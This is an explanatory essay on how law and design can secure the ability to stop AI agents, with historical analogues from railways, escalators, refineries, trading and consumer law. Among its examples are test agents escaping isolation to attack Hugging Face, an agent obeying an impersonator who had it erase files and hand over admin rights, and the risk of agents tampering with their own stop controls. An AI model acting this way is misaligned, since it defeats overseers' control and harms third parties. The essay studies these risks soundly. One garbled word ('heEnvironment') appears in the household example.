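# Stopping AI systems as a legal right, a design requirement or an organisational duty

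## What stopping an AI system involves and the forms a rule about it can take

Stopping an AI system means ending or suspending its operation, one of its tasks, or its use on a particular person. A stop can be as small as a user cancelling a request halfway through, or as large as a company withdrawing a model from all its users. An emergency mechanism for stopping a system is popularly called a kill switch. Some laws give individuals a right to stop a system or refuse its use on them. Others require manufacturers to build in a way to stop their systems, require companies to keep people and procedures ready to do so, or let a public authority order a shutdown. People disagree about which kind of rule makes it likely that someone will stop a harmful system in time without making it likely that someone will stop a harmless one by mistake.

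The question has become more urgent with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks over several steps using tools such as email, payments or code. The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that a chatbot that invents a fact misinforms its user, while an agent acts on the invented fact and may delete the wrong file. Switching the agent off afterwards does not restore the file. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) complain in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want kill switches but leave unclear who triggers one, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. Much of that confusion comes from the word "stop".

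### The different kinds of stop

The narrowest way to stop an AI system is to end one task. For example, a user tells an agent to abandon a hotel booking, and the agent goes on sorting the user's email.

A person can also refuse to have a system used on them. A job applicant who declines automated screening does not stop the software from screening other applicants, and probably does not mind that it continues. Similarly, as Perez notes, people who contest a loan decision or a grade want someone to revisit the decision, and halting the model would not help them.

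Suspending a service stops people from using an AI system through it, but the model behind the service may keep running for other purposes. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a suspension when a provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious.

Withdrawing a model goes further. In the best-known case, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, with the last stage on July 1. A company can withdraw a model this way when it controls access to the servers that run it. Copies on a customer's own machines are harder to shut down. According to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, shutting them down remotely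 requires some form of access to the device and works only if the user does not disable the mechanism.

Halting development is different because the system may have no outside users yet. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments. The pause was only partial because, as Perez points out, development continued.

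Any of these stops may be temporary or final. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) distinguish reversible suspension, which stores a system's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its current state, from permanent deletion. They ask whether the law could still allow an off-switch for future AI systems that held legal rights, but the distinction is useful outside that debate too. If a system is suspended by mistake, it can be restarted, and the harm is limited to the lost time and whatever went wrong while it was off. Mistaken deletion may make it impossible to recover the system or the evidence of what it did.

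### Where a halt can take hold

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) defines an agent by its reliance on an AI model, such as a large language model, to interpret and reason about its situation. The model only produces requests for actions, and a separate program carries them out. If the model is asked to send an email, for example, it writes a request to send one, and a program that holds the password to the email account sends it. Perez concludes that because this program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking a password or digital key, closing an account or cutting a connection. These measures work whatever the model writes, even if it writes that it refuses to stop.

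Perez identifies six sites at which someone can halt a running agent, and different parties tend to control them. In the table, a provider is the company that develops a system or model and offers it under its own name, and a deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there leaves running or undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The model's provider | Instructions that the model has already issued may still go through |
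| The connections to tools and services | The deployer | The program may retry, switch to another tool or find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | The deployer or a cloud company | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still answers everyone else |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The program keeps running, with requests to tools already on their way |
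| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls govern who acquires chips, and have no hold on chips already in operation |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | Effects on other systems remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs that would explain them |

No single halt in this table stops the whole system, and no combination of them undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, placing orders or changing records. Gulf News warns businesses not to take a quiet dashboard as a sign that a problem is over, because connected services may still be working through earlier instructions. It cites August 2026 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models, because ending the agent's own processes may not be enough.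 The guidance also advises organisations to keep the agent, its supporting infrastructure and the service running the model separate where they can, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. This separation should make it easier to halt one part without guessing what else will stop.

How technically hard it is to stop an AI system depends on how many copies are running and whether anyone knows where they are. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since somebody can unplug a cable. He called doing the same worldwide almost impossible. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could wait for a message every minute and stop working if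 none arrived. This would reverse the usual default, because the system would halt unless an authority acted to keep it running. Perez says the scheme's effectiveness depends on who sends the message and on what evidence.

The list of six is open-ended, and an incident in July 2026 has already added to it. During an internal OpenAI test, about 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate through a shared repository of software components. They reached the open internet, and 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone could have intervened at the repository, but it was Hugging Face that stopped the intrusion, using its own defences and without knowing where the intrusion came from. It had control over only the systems under attack, not the agents. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

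### Three meanings of a "right to stop"

A legal entitlement to stop an AI system could mean at least three things, which differ in what the holder can do if the system keeps running. The usual way to distinguish them comes from Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918), an American legal theorist who broke rights down into basic components. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines all three. A person has a claim that someone else do something if the other person owes them a duty to do it. A person has a power if they can change their own legal position or another's. For example, a ship's captain who orders a sailor to scrub the deck creates a new duty for the sailor. A person has a privilege, which many writers call a liberty, to do something if they have no duty not to do it.

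If the right to stop an AI system is a claim, the operator owes the holder a duty to halt the system when the holder asks. An operator that ignores the request wrongs the holder, who can seek a remedy.

If the right is a power, the holder changes what the operator may do by saying "stop". The operator immediately loses its permission to act on the holder's behalf, even if nobody at the company has read the message. In practice, a claim to a halt "on request" already contains a small power, because the request creates the duty, much as an innkeeper's duty to a traveller arises when the traveller asks for a room and offers to pay. The difference between a bare claim and a power to withdraw permission matters when the operator is slow. Under a bare claim, a court would ask whether the company halted as quickly as its duty required. Under the power, anything the agent does after the message is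 unauthorised, even if the staff worked as fast as they could, unless the law gives them a period of grace.

A liberty is weaker than either, because it means only that the holder may stop the system without being liable for doing so. Nobody has to provide a way to stop it, keep that within reach or leave the system off afterwards. A liberty is still worth having where hesitation is dangerous, because a person who fears a lawsuit may not act.

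Hohfeld's scheme also includes the immunity, which is protection against another party's power to change one's legal position. An operator that may rewrite its terms of service can remove a contractual right to stop an AI system. The right is secure only if its holder has an immunity against such changes.

### Rules addressed to makers, organisations and governments

The other legal forms do not depend on a request from an individual. A design requirement makes the ability to halt a condition of selling or using a product; the standard example is the EU AI Act's "stop" button for high-risk systems. An organisational duty obliges a company or public body to have people and procedures that stop a system, and to use them when a trigger occurs (an event or evidence that calls for a stop). A public stop power lets a regulator, minister or court order a halt or a withdrawal. Perez sorted forty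 instruments of AI governance by these three mechanisms and found a binding stop requirement of any kind in only seven. The survey leaves out measures directed at a single user, so it mostly excludes personal rights to stop.

| Legal form | Who acts | When | Who answers for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The operator | On the holder's request | The operator, to the holder |
| Power | The holder | Whenever the holder gives valid notice | The operator, for what it does without permission afterwards |
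| Liberty | The holder | Whenever the holder can reach a control | Nobody, if the control is missing or does not work |
| Design requirement | The provider | Before sale or use | The provider, for a missing or defective control |
| Organisational duty | The organisation's staff | When the trigger occurs | The organisation, usually to a regulator |
| Public stop power | The authority orders and the company carries out | When the legal conditions for an order exist | The company for disobeying, the authority for an unlawful order |

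A design requirement can ensure that an AI system has a stop button, but not that anyone presses it. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and weakens a company's competitive position. An organisational duty is meant to overcome that reluctance. Under an internal OpenAI rule of this type, described by Gulf News, staff should pause the activity after the most severe monitoring alerts unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, so they should pause if they are still unsure. But OpenAI both wrote the trigger and judges whether it has occurred. A public stop power gives that judgement to an authority that may know much less about the system.

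### One household, three payments

In a hypothetical case, a household agent pays its owner's bills. One company sells the agent and runs its program, another runs the model, and a bank holds the money. At noon the owner notices that the agent has been paying a roofer she never hired, and she tells it to stop. The first instalment settled yesterday. The second went to the bank this morning and is still pending. The program is scheduled to pay the home insurance premium on Friday.

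Stopping the system would affect each of these payments differently. Friday's premium will not go out if the halt stops the program that holds the schedule, but if only the model stops, the program may still pay it. Stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, as Gulf News notes of a similar case, so somebody has to check whether the pending instalment can still be cancelled. The settled instalment will be recovered only if someone repays it. A fully successful halt could also cause harm by leaving the house uninsured. A safe state is a condition in which the halted system causes no further harm. Here it would mean stopping the roofer's money and either paying the premium or warning the owner about it.

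A claim against the agent company entitles the owner to have it stop Friday's payment and, if its duty to halt covers instructions already sent, ask the bank to cancel them. Any claim against the bank would be separate and would depend on payment law and her account contract. A power to withdraw permission makes any later payment unauthorised as between her and the company, which helps her in a dispute over who bears the loss. The money may still leave her account, because the bank cannot tell from the instruction that she has withdrawn permission, so a law that creates such a power has to settle when the bank is bound by it. A liberty allows her to unplug the device in her kitchen or revoke the agent's access to her account without owing the company anything. Unplugging the device achieves little if the program runs in a data centre. Revoking access is much more effective, though it may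 also come too late for the pending instalment.

Suppose the owner is on a flight and her brother, who is staying in the house and has no account, sees the payments on a screen. He has no claim, and heEnvironment has given no permission that he could withdraw. A law could give him the liberty to intervene, but he would still need a control to use. Perez imagines an agent letting a connected oven overheat while the only person present is a child with no account, and proposes that physical equipment have a marked manual control that anyone can use without a password. This design looks less attractive for payments, because any guest could then stop the insurance, and an agent that obeys whoever sounds entitled is itself a hazard. Perez describes a stranger who adopted the display name of an agent's owner and got the agent to switch itself off, erase its files and hand over its administrator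 rights.

A different design requirement would help more. Perez suggests that for selected actions the law could require a delay between the instruction and its irreversible effect, such as holding a transfer before it settles. The owner could then still stop the pending instalment when she lands, and the brother would only have to get word to her. An organisational duty would also give him someone to telephone. If the bank had to examine credible fraud warnings from any source, it would no longer matter that he has no account there, although a duty owed to the bank's regulator would leave him with no remedy if the staff ignored him. A public stop power could halt every household agent with the same fault, but it would suspend the neighbours' rent payments along with the roofer's instalments. For this household, it would very likely come after the second instalment had settled.

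## Emergency stops on railways, in factories and in automated trading, 1868 to 2018

Anyone may stop an escalator in an emergency without logging in or asking permission. Long before AI agents existed, lawmakers set similar rules for dangerous machines, usually combining a duty to fit a stopping device, a duty to respond when it was triggered, and a right for certain people to use it. They assigned these duties and rights mostly according to what a sudden stop would do, since halting an escalator is usually safe but halting a refinery can kill people.

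### Why train passengers have an alarm and drivers have the brake

British railway carriages in the 1860s were mostly divided into closed compartments, and a passenger in trouble had no good way of reaching the crew. In section 22 of the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament required every company to provide and maintain "efficient means of communication" between passengers and staff on trains that ran more than twenty miles without stopping. The Board of Trade, the government department that supervised railways, had to approve the equipment. A company that failed to comply risked a penalty of up to £10 each time, and a passenger who used the equipment without good cause also risked a penalty.

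This section contained a design requirement, a duty to keep the equipment working, and a liberty for passengers to use it, but it gave passengers no right to stop the train.

Compliance was poor. In August 1869 John Bright, the minister in charge of the Board, told the Commons that all the lines in question now had some system. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the Board had approved three that worked by rope and one that Bright believed was electric. Yet in 1875 a later minister, Sir Charles Adderley, said that only three companies had approved systems. Hansard also records that he did not intend to prosecute the others for the £10 penalty while a Royal Commission was considering the question.

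The driver controlled the brakes. From 1889 Britain's Board of Trade could order companies to fit passenger trains with continuous, self-applying brakes, and in 1893 the US Congress required continuous brakes on interstate railroads so that the engineer could control the train's speed. A passenger who could stop a train anywhere would endanger other people, because a stopped train obstructs the one behind it.

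Perez found the procedure for protecting a stopped train in the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book. The guard at the rear had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box first, and clip small explosive charges called detonators to the rail. Engine drivers, guards, gatekeepers and other railway staff likely to be near an obstruction all carried detonators on duty, so any of them could stop the next train. A driver who ran over a detonator had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of a further signal as a danger signal. Mark Nitzberg has suggested a similar rule for data-centre chips, which would stop working when an expected message failed to arrive.

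The effect of a passenger alarm now depends on where the train is. On London Underground's Central Line, pulling the handle applies the emergency brake only if at least part of the train is at a platform. Anywhere else, the train continues to the next station, where staff can deal with an emergency more easily than in a tunnel. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014) reconstructs an incident in which the alarm worked but passengers still climbed out of the train.

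On August 25, 2013, staff at Notting Hill Gate reported a burning smell from a departing train. Controllers then had 73 seconds to tell the driver to wait at the next station, Holland Park, but nobody did. One controller was taking over from another at the time. The train had moved about five metres out of Holland Park when a passenger pulled a handle and the brake stopped it, with the front car partly in the tunnel. The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they were shouting about a fight. He called the controller and went to investigate without his handheld radio, so the controllers could not reach him when they saw on CCTV that people were climbing out.

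Passengers set off seven alarms in just under three minutes, and the driver's training had covered only one at a time. He thought the new alarms were the same one sounding again. The equipment made this worse, because pressing the talk button after a new alarm cut off the car he was speaking to and connected him to the car with the latest alarm, without showing him which car it was. About 13 people, including at least two children, climbed over the barriers between the cars to reach the platform. The driver opened the doors just under four minutes after the train had stopped.

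Nobody reported an injury, and the investigators concluded that the passengers had been at virtually no risk from fire. The more serious danger was that somebody climbing out would fall onto the track and touch a live rail. London Underground had kept the doors shut for a similar reason. If part of a train was in a tunnel, the driver had to investigate before opening the doors, in case people stepped out beside the live rail. If the whole train had been at the platform, he would have had to open the doors before investigating.

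The passengers used the alarm properly but saw hardly any sign that anyone was responding. AI companies could fairly easily repeat this failure. Someone who tells an agent to stop and gets no confirmation may start closing accounts and deleting files, and could do more damage than the agent. Seven alarms were too many for an experienced driver, and a fault in a popular agent might produce thousands at once.

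London Underground later reviewed the alarm's design and proposed no further action, according to the Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Recommendation(s) Status*. Much the same thing happened at Clapham Common in May 2023, when about 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves out of a smoky train that was only partly alongside the platform, according to the Branch's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024). In comments on that report quoted by Railway Gazette, Andrew Hall, the Chief Inspector of Rail Accidents, said that Holland Park had been a training example for some years and had then dropped out of the syllabus. An organisational duty to respond depends on staff being currently trained, and managers get few reminders to keep up training for rare emergencies.

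Misuse of the emergency handle on trains has been a nuisance from the beginning. In 1933 the handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use, and pulling it without reasonable cause is still an offence. One train operator, Greater Anglia, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. That much disruption is tolerable for a railway. The penalty probably helps, because a person has to be on the train to pull the handle and other passengers may be watching. An online stop control lacks both protections, so one person could use a script to trigger it repeatedly from another country.

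### A button that anyone may press

Stopping an escalator takes much less coordination, since it does not endanger the next one. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop override the machine's other functions.

A related standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the controls to bring the machine to rest, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop is also controlled but leaves the power on.

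The distinction applies quite well to the household agent that paid the wrong roofer. Revoking all its passwords mid-task would resemble category 0. In something like category 1, it would cancel or finish its pending payments and then lose access, while in category 2 it would sit idle but keep its access. A controlled stop, however, depends on the controls still working. If the model itself has gone wrong, it should not manage its own shutdown, and a separate conventional program would have to cancel the payments.

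Escalators have more than one kind of stop. Staff can use a glide stop for ordinary reasons. In the Washington transit system, it slowed the steps gently over 60 inches. The emergency button stops the steps at once and can throw riders off balance. For years Washington's transit authority did not publicise its emergency buttons because it feared that pranksters would use them. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled them.

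At Davis station, just outside Boston, bystanders failed to use a marked stop button in an emergency. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator there, and his clothing caught in the machinery and tightened around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about a dozen people walked past before somebody called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes later. Perez adds that two people pulled at McCluskey briefly and moved on. Nobody used the button beside them until a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

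The transit authority responded with a campaign about the stop buttons. Its statement, quoted in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, stressed that anyone can stop an escalator by pressing the red button at the top or bottom. The neighbouring City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) advised riders to notice where the buttons are as they approach.

On July 31 the same escalator caught another rider's clothing. WHDH (2026) reported that this time the person ahead pressed the button, and Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. Axios (2026) noted that the rider went to hospital with a hand injury.

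The campaign may well have helped, but two accidents are too few to tell, and in July somebody was immediately in front of the rider, near the button. The accidents do show that the outcome can still go either way when a stop device works and people are legally free to use it. Psychologists and engineers have studied why people fail to intervene, and their findings are as relevant to AI as to escalators.

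Most AI failures would also be harder for a bystander to recognise. A man caught in an escalator is visibly in trouble, whereas a fraudulent payment by an agent looks like any other payment. When anyone present can press the red button, it may be impossible to establish afterwards who did, and in 1997 Maryland's highest court refused to infer that a store was at fault in an escalator case of this kind. A software control, by contrast, can record who used it and when, which would make it easier to let strangers stop a system and deal with abuse afterwards.

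### When an abrupt halt is dangerous

Letting everyone use the stop button makes sense only if stopping is safe. A refinery or chemical reactor holds material under pressure, at high temperature or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power may also stop the equipment that controls these conditions, which can cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. The operators therefore have to shut the plant down in an order that engineers work out in advance.

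If an alarm sounds and the operators fail to correct the problem, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves can take the plant to a defined safe state once a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design this system so that a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards the safe state. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the automatic system fails. The company has to maintain these protections and show, in a written hazard analysis or safety report, that they are adequate.

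An emergency stop doesn't help if people misread the warning that should prompt them to use it. In 2014, alarms at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure inside a building. Staff put it down to a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017, malware later called Triton, built to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant, accidentally shut the plant down. Investigators found the malware only because of that shutdown. An AI agent with access to its own stop controls might also tamper with them, so the case supports denying it that access.

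A machine can also become dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off the fuel and the electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and just before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules on securing unattended trains, which treated holding a stopped train in place as a separate duty from stopping it.

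How much of this applies to AI depends on what the system is doing. A chatbot can safely be cut off mid-sentence. But if an agent is moving a company's records to a new server and has deleted some originals before anyone has checked the copies, cutting it off might lose the records. Perez makes the comparison with an agent's scheduled tasks and the instructions it has already sent, each of which a clean stop has to close.

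Engineers can define a refinery's safe state because they know what the refinery does. But a general-purpose agent takes on tasks that its maker never listed, so no one can write its whole shutdown sequence in advance. The maker could still define a safe state for each tool the agent uses, such as the one that makes payments.

### Refusing a task and stopping the plant

A worker who sees a danger often cannot safely shut the process down. American law first protected that worker's freedom to walk away. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory in Ohio refused to go onto a mesh screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. Managers sent them home without pay and reprimanded them. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that protects employees who refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them.

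In Hohfeld's terms, the employee has a liberty to refuse the task and a claim that the employer not punish the refusal. The liberty is valuable because the risk of losing a job is a strong reason to keep quiet. But it does not entitle the employee to shut down the machine, and the employer may ask someone else to do the work.

Stop-work authority goes further by letting a worker halt a job, including other people's work on it. Many companies grant it by internal policy. California wrote a version into law after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012. Under its refinery rule, in force since October 2017, employers must let any employee who sees a hazard in the process recommend shutting it down, partly or completely. They must also let the qualified operator who runs the unit order such a shutdown.

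This division seems sensible where an abrupt halt is dangerous. A maintenance worker may be the first to notice a leak but not know which valve to close first. The operator knows the sequence and, under the rule, can start it without first persuading a manager worried about lost production. The weakness is that an operator may dismiss a good recommendation, much as the staff at La Porte explained away the alarms.

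Both precedents need adapting for AI. The Whirlpool rule covers danger to the worker, but a bank employee who sees software wrongly rejecting loan applicants is in no physical danger, and refusing to use the software would not stop it. California's rule fits better, because any employee could report the problem and a trained person could suspend the software. But a refinery has a qualified operator in charge of each unit, whereas separate companies may control an AI agent's model, program and bank account, and there may be nobody with the authority or knowledge to halt all three.

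Governments can also intervene in a plant, though their powers vary in strength. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the people there and recommend action, and the Secretary of Labor must then ask a federal court for an order. The order must let in the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order for up to sixty days when there is no time for a lawsuit. EU countries must prohibit the operation of a hazardous site whose safety measures are seriously deficient. Regulators can also ground aircraft and suspend robotaxi permits, but all such orders come too late for a failure that takes minutes.

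### Stopping a program that trades faster than people can react

Of these older cases, a trading failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital most closely resembles a misbehaving AI agent, although it involved no AI. On August 1, 2012, Knight's automated router sent millions of orders to the market over 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This resulted in more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

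Knight's staff did not correctly diagnose the fault. In trying to fix it, they removed new code from the seven servers on which it was working properly, which spread the fault to those servers too. Shutdown costs sometimes make companies slow to stop a system, as Michael Vermeer argued about AI, but they cannot explain Knight's delay, every minute of which cost it about $10 million on average. Knight also needed no outsider's permission to switch off its own router.

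Knight's staff had also missed an earlier warning. Before the market opened that morning, a Knight system sent them 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error. As at La Porte, nobody recognised the evidence as a reason to stop. The SEC acknowledged that Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, but said that they offered a chance to fix the problem before trading began.

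A legal duty already existed under the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010 and which took effect in 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to a market to establish, document and maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures, as the law firm WilmerHale explains in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. The broker must directly manage the controls and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC mainly supervises firms and punishes those that fail to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, far less than the failure itself had cost.

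The American rule works mainly by preventing bad orders. The European Union added an explicit emergency stop, which has applied since January 2018. Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that use trading algorithms to have a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they are connected to. Under a separate article, compliance officers must either have direct access to this function or be able at all times to reach someone who does. National regulators supervise the firms and can demand information about their algorithms, but article 12 leaves the decision to cancel with the firm.

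Cancelling affects only unexecuted orders. A Knight employee who had cancelled everything after one minute would have saved most of the money, but the trades from that first minute would have stood. Cancelling would not have recovered the roofer's first instalment either, because it had already settled. Automatic limits are therefore the more important protection when software acts quickly, because they stop an order before anyone has to notice it. A spending limit on an agent could do the same for payments to a new roofer. However, somebody has to choose the limits in advance, and they don't prevent harm that stays below them.

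Neither trading rule gives outsiders the power to stop a system. Knight's customers had no right to halt the router, and such a right would probably not have helped them, since nothing in a customer's own small order would have revealed the problem. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to base AI safety on personal rights to stop, because the people affected by a fast automated system may be the last to learn that it has failed.

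Trading firms have an advantage over most users of AI agents because their orders go to a known set of venues with a standard way of cancelling them. An agent may act through an email account, a web browser and a payment service, and no common command cancels everything it has started. Article 12 also requires a firm to be able to identify which algorithm, trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. A similar requirement for AI agents would be a useful first step, because without it a company has to choose between stopping all its agents and guessing which one is at fault.

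## Consumer rights to withdraw, cancel and opt out of contracts, 1972 to 2026

Consumer law gives buyers a cooling-off period of some days after certain purchases, during which they can cancel the contract without showing that the product is faulty or that the seller lied. Unlike a train passenger who pulls the alarm or a worker who refuses a dangerous task, they need no reason to do so.

In Hohfeld's terms, a consumer's right to withdraw is mainly a power, since the buyer's notice ends the contract whether or not the seller agrees. It usually comes with a claim to a refund. A right that requires no proof looks like a promising model for stopping AI systems, because people who want to stop one often can't prove that it is doing anything wrong. But withdrawal ends only the buyer's own contract, and the product stays on sale to everyone else.

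### Cancelling without a reason

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, issued its Cooling-Off Rule in October 1972. According to the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015), the agency had found door-to-door salespeople lying to get inside, applying heavy pressure and charging high prices for poor goods. The rule gives the buyer three business days to cancel. The seller must explain this right aloud and provide two copies of a cancellation form, one to send back and one to keep. According to the FTC's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (1995), a seller who receives a valid cancellation has ten business days to refund the money, return anything the buyer traded in and say whether it will collect the goods.

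European lawmakers relied less on sellers' dishonesty to justify a right to cancel. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive of 20 December 1985 to protect the consumer* (1985) is based on surprise. Even when the trader is honest, the trader starts the negotiation, and the consumer is unprepared and often cannot compare the offer with others. The directive gave consumers at least seven days to cancel after receiving written notice of the right, and a cancellation counted if they sent it before the deadline.

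The European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), usually called the Consumer Rights Directive, gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from purchases made on the doorstep or at a distance, including online. The period runs from delivery for goods and from the day of the contract for services. If the trader fails to mention the right, the consumer may get up to twelve more months. The trader must refund the price and standard delivery within 14 days of the consumer's notice, but can withhold the refund on goods until the trader receives them or the consumer proves that they have been sent. The consumer normally pays the return postage, and also pays for any wear beyond that needed to examine the goods.

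A seller who can talk someone into a bad purchase could probably talk them out of the right to cancel it too, so the 1985 directive barred consumers from waiving that right. Hohfeld would call this protection an immunity. In the American review that ended in 2015, the Direct Selling Association, a trade group, wanted its members to be allowed to substitute their own return policies, which it described as often more generous. The FTC refused because, without a federal minimum, sellers and consumers could end up negotiating the right itself on the doorstep. An AI company's terms of service raise the same problem less visibly, since few users negotiate or read them.

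All these rules have exceptions. The American rule now covers sales of $25 or more in the home and $130 or more at other temporary locations, such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, but not sales made entirely online. The European rules have more exceptions. Consumers cannot, for example, withdraw from contracts for personalised goods, food that spoils quickly, a hotel room on fixed dates, or anything whose price follows a financial market. They also cannot withdraw from a service that the trader has fully performed if they agreed to an early start and acknowledged that they would lose the right.

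Most of these exceptions apply where cancelling the purchase would let the consumer speculate at the trader's expense or leave the trader with a loss it could not recover, such as the price of a hotel room for a night that has already passed.

### A right that few people used

The American rule relies heavily on written notice. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), by the law professor Jeff Sovern, surveyed businesses that had to give customers this notice to test how well it works. The businesses reported that customers almost never cancelled. In his subtitle, Sovern called the notices a forty-year natural experiment in "illusory consumer protection".

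That is a harsh verdict to base on what sellers remember about their own customers. The cancellation rate would also be low if most buyers were content, or if sellers behaved better because they knew buyers could cancel. Still, the FTC wrote the rule because it believed that many people were buying under pressure and deception. If so, more buyers should have wanted their money back than cancelled, and it seems likely that many never read the form or were too embarrassed to use it. People would probably neglect a right to stop an AI system in the same way if it appeared only in a notice.

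Customers who buy online don't face a salesman at the door, but the seller controls every screen they must go through to withdraw or cancel. Hogan Lovells' *EU consumer protection law update* describes consumers having to search for forms, write their own emails or work through customer-support menus to withdraw. Designs that steer or obstruct people in this way are known as dark patterns.

Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz measured how strong the effect is in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021). They told a large sample of American adults that they had been signed up for an identity-theft protection plan, which was free at first and then had a monthly fee, and recorded how many kept it. One group saw a plain choice between accepting and declining. A second group faced mild obstruction. Their screen had an accept button marked as recommended and another button labelled only as leading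 to other options, and to decline they had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data. A third group also had to wait through timed screens of information about identity theft and then answer a confusingly worded question.

In the plain version, 11.3 percent of people accepted the plan. Mild obstruction raised that to 25.8 percent and aggressive obstruction to 41.9 percent. Raising the monthly fee made no significant difference, so the layout of the screens mattered more than the price. Aggressive obstruction annoyed people, but mild obstruction provoked little backlash, so it is more attractive to a company that wants to keep its customers' goodwill.

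A second experiment tested the tactics separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it laborious to refuse worked especially well, while telling people to hurry did not. Participants in the experiments were deciding whether to refuse a cheap service, and someone watching an agent empty their bank account would surely try harder. Even so, a trick question is harder to answer correctly in a hurry, and each extra screen gives the agent more time to act.

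### The withdrawal button

The European Union's answer was to make the right part of the shop's design. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 added an article to the Consumer Rights Directive that requires a withdrawal function wherever a trader concludes contracts through a website or app and the consumer has a right to withdraw. National rules had to apply from June 19, 2026. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2023) sets out the procedure:

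1. The trader displays a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear. It has to be prominent, easy to reach and available for the whole withdrawal period.
2. The consumer opens it and gives or confirms a name, the contract in question and an electronic address for the reply. Someone who has already logged in should not have to identify themselves again.
3. The consumer presses a second control, labelled "confirm withdrawal" or an equivalent.
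4. The trader sends an acknowledgement without undue delay, in a form the consumer can keep, with the content of the statement and the date and time of its submission.

A withdrawal is in time if the consumer submits the statement before the period expires, however long the trader takes to read it. Under the 2011 directive the consumer has to prove that the withdrawal took place, and a dated acknowledgement from the trader provides most of that proof. The consumer also learns from it that the stop has registered, which the passengers at Holland Park badly needed to know.

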